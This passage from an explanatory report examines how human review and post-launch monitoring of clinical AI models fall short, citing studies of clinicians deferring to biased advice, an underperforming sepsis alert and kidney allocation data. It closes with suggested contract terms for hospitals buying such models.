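Hospitals often promise that a clinician will check every recommendation. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested how well this works by asking 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without help and about 76% with a reasonably accurate model. When the model was deliberately biased, for example by diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, their accuracy fell to about 62%. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop.

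Experience helps clinicians catch wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group was right 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

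The way a model presents its advice also matters. Hammaad Adam and colleagues (2022) gave people biased advice about whether to call the police in a mental health emergency. Direct recommendations biased their decisions, but a flag that only reported a risk of violence did not. Clinicians can also record their own opinion before they see the model's advice. In a small 2022 study of veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that this made them less likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong.

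People in these experiments had time to think, but reviewers at insurers may not. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. But nobody can check a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. Staff also have a reason to defer to a model if their employer measures how often they agree with it, as naviHealth reportedly did with nH Predict.

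Even a careful reviewer would find no mistake in patient C's low rank, because it follows from an accurate forecast. The reviewer can help only if the rules allow exceptions to the objective. The kidney figures show why someone then needs to check who benefits from those exceptions.

### Who watches after launch?

A model that worked for its developer can fail in another hospital. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic, a medical records company, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The alert had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 or more, and it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Many hospitals do not test models on their own patients. In a 2023 survey analysed by Paige Nong and colleagues, 61% of US hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested them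 for bias.

A separate organisation, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), monitors the kidney transplant system. It publishes detailed results every year, but it can report only what it has defined and what staff record. SRTR did not have a final definition of out-of-order allocation until June 2025, when the practice was already common. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* adds that inconsistent codes had hidden some cases.

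Monitoring can also come too late for many patients. For decades, laboratories used a formula that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, which delayed when these patients could start accruing waiting time for a transplant. A 2023 policy of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) restored the lost time. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that transplants rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, but that the rate has since begun to fall.

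A hospital has to decide in advance what result would make it stop using a model, which is difficult when a group of patients is small. Suppose a model misses 20% of patients who need an alert, and the hospital worries that it misses 40% of those with a particular disability. Only 20 patients with that disability need an alert each year.

| Act if the model misses at least | Chance of acting if the true rate is 40% | Chance of acting if the true rate is 20% |
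|---|---|---|
| 6 of the 20 | 87% | 20% |
| 8 of the 20 | 58% | 3% |

If the hospital waited for stronger evidence, it would often leave a harmful model running for another year. It could investigate individual cases after six misses and suspend the model for that group after eight. Pooling results with other hospitals would give a clearer answer sooner.

The hospital also needs to follow patients who did not get treatment. If it counts only the outcomes of people the model selected, it will never learn how many of the others would have benefited.

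### What a hospital should ask for

A hospital buying a model optimized for a total outcome across all patients could put the following terms in the contract or its own policy. No trial has tested them together.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| The seller states the target, time horizon and exclusions, and shows how the ranking changes with a longer or shorter horizon. | The UK liver score's five-year limit favoured older patients. |
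| The seller tests traits singly and together, and the hospital then runs the model on its own records, with results by age and disability. | Combined traits changed priority for a kidney, and the sepsis alert did worse in Michigan than its maker had reported. |
| Patients see who would gain and lose before the hospital chooses the objective, and the hospital sets a date for deciding. | Simulations exposed LYFT's effect on older people, but the revision took 11 years. |
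| The hospital corrects errors without waiting for agreement on the objective. | Late-listed kidney patients waited years for a fix that did not depend on the dispute about age. |
| Someone independent automatically reviews refusals that could cause serious harm, and can change a patient's rank. | Few people appeal insurance denials, and the UK liver panel controls only entry to the list. |
| Reviewers have enough time, and nobody rewards them for agreeing with the model. | Clinicians often followed wrong advice even in unhurried experiments. |
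| Staff record every override, the reason for it and who benefited. | Kidneys placed out of order went more often to privately insured patients. |
| A named person can suspend the model, using limits for each subgroup that the hospital set before launch. | Official kidney reports lacked a definition of out-of-order allocation until it was common. |
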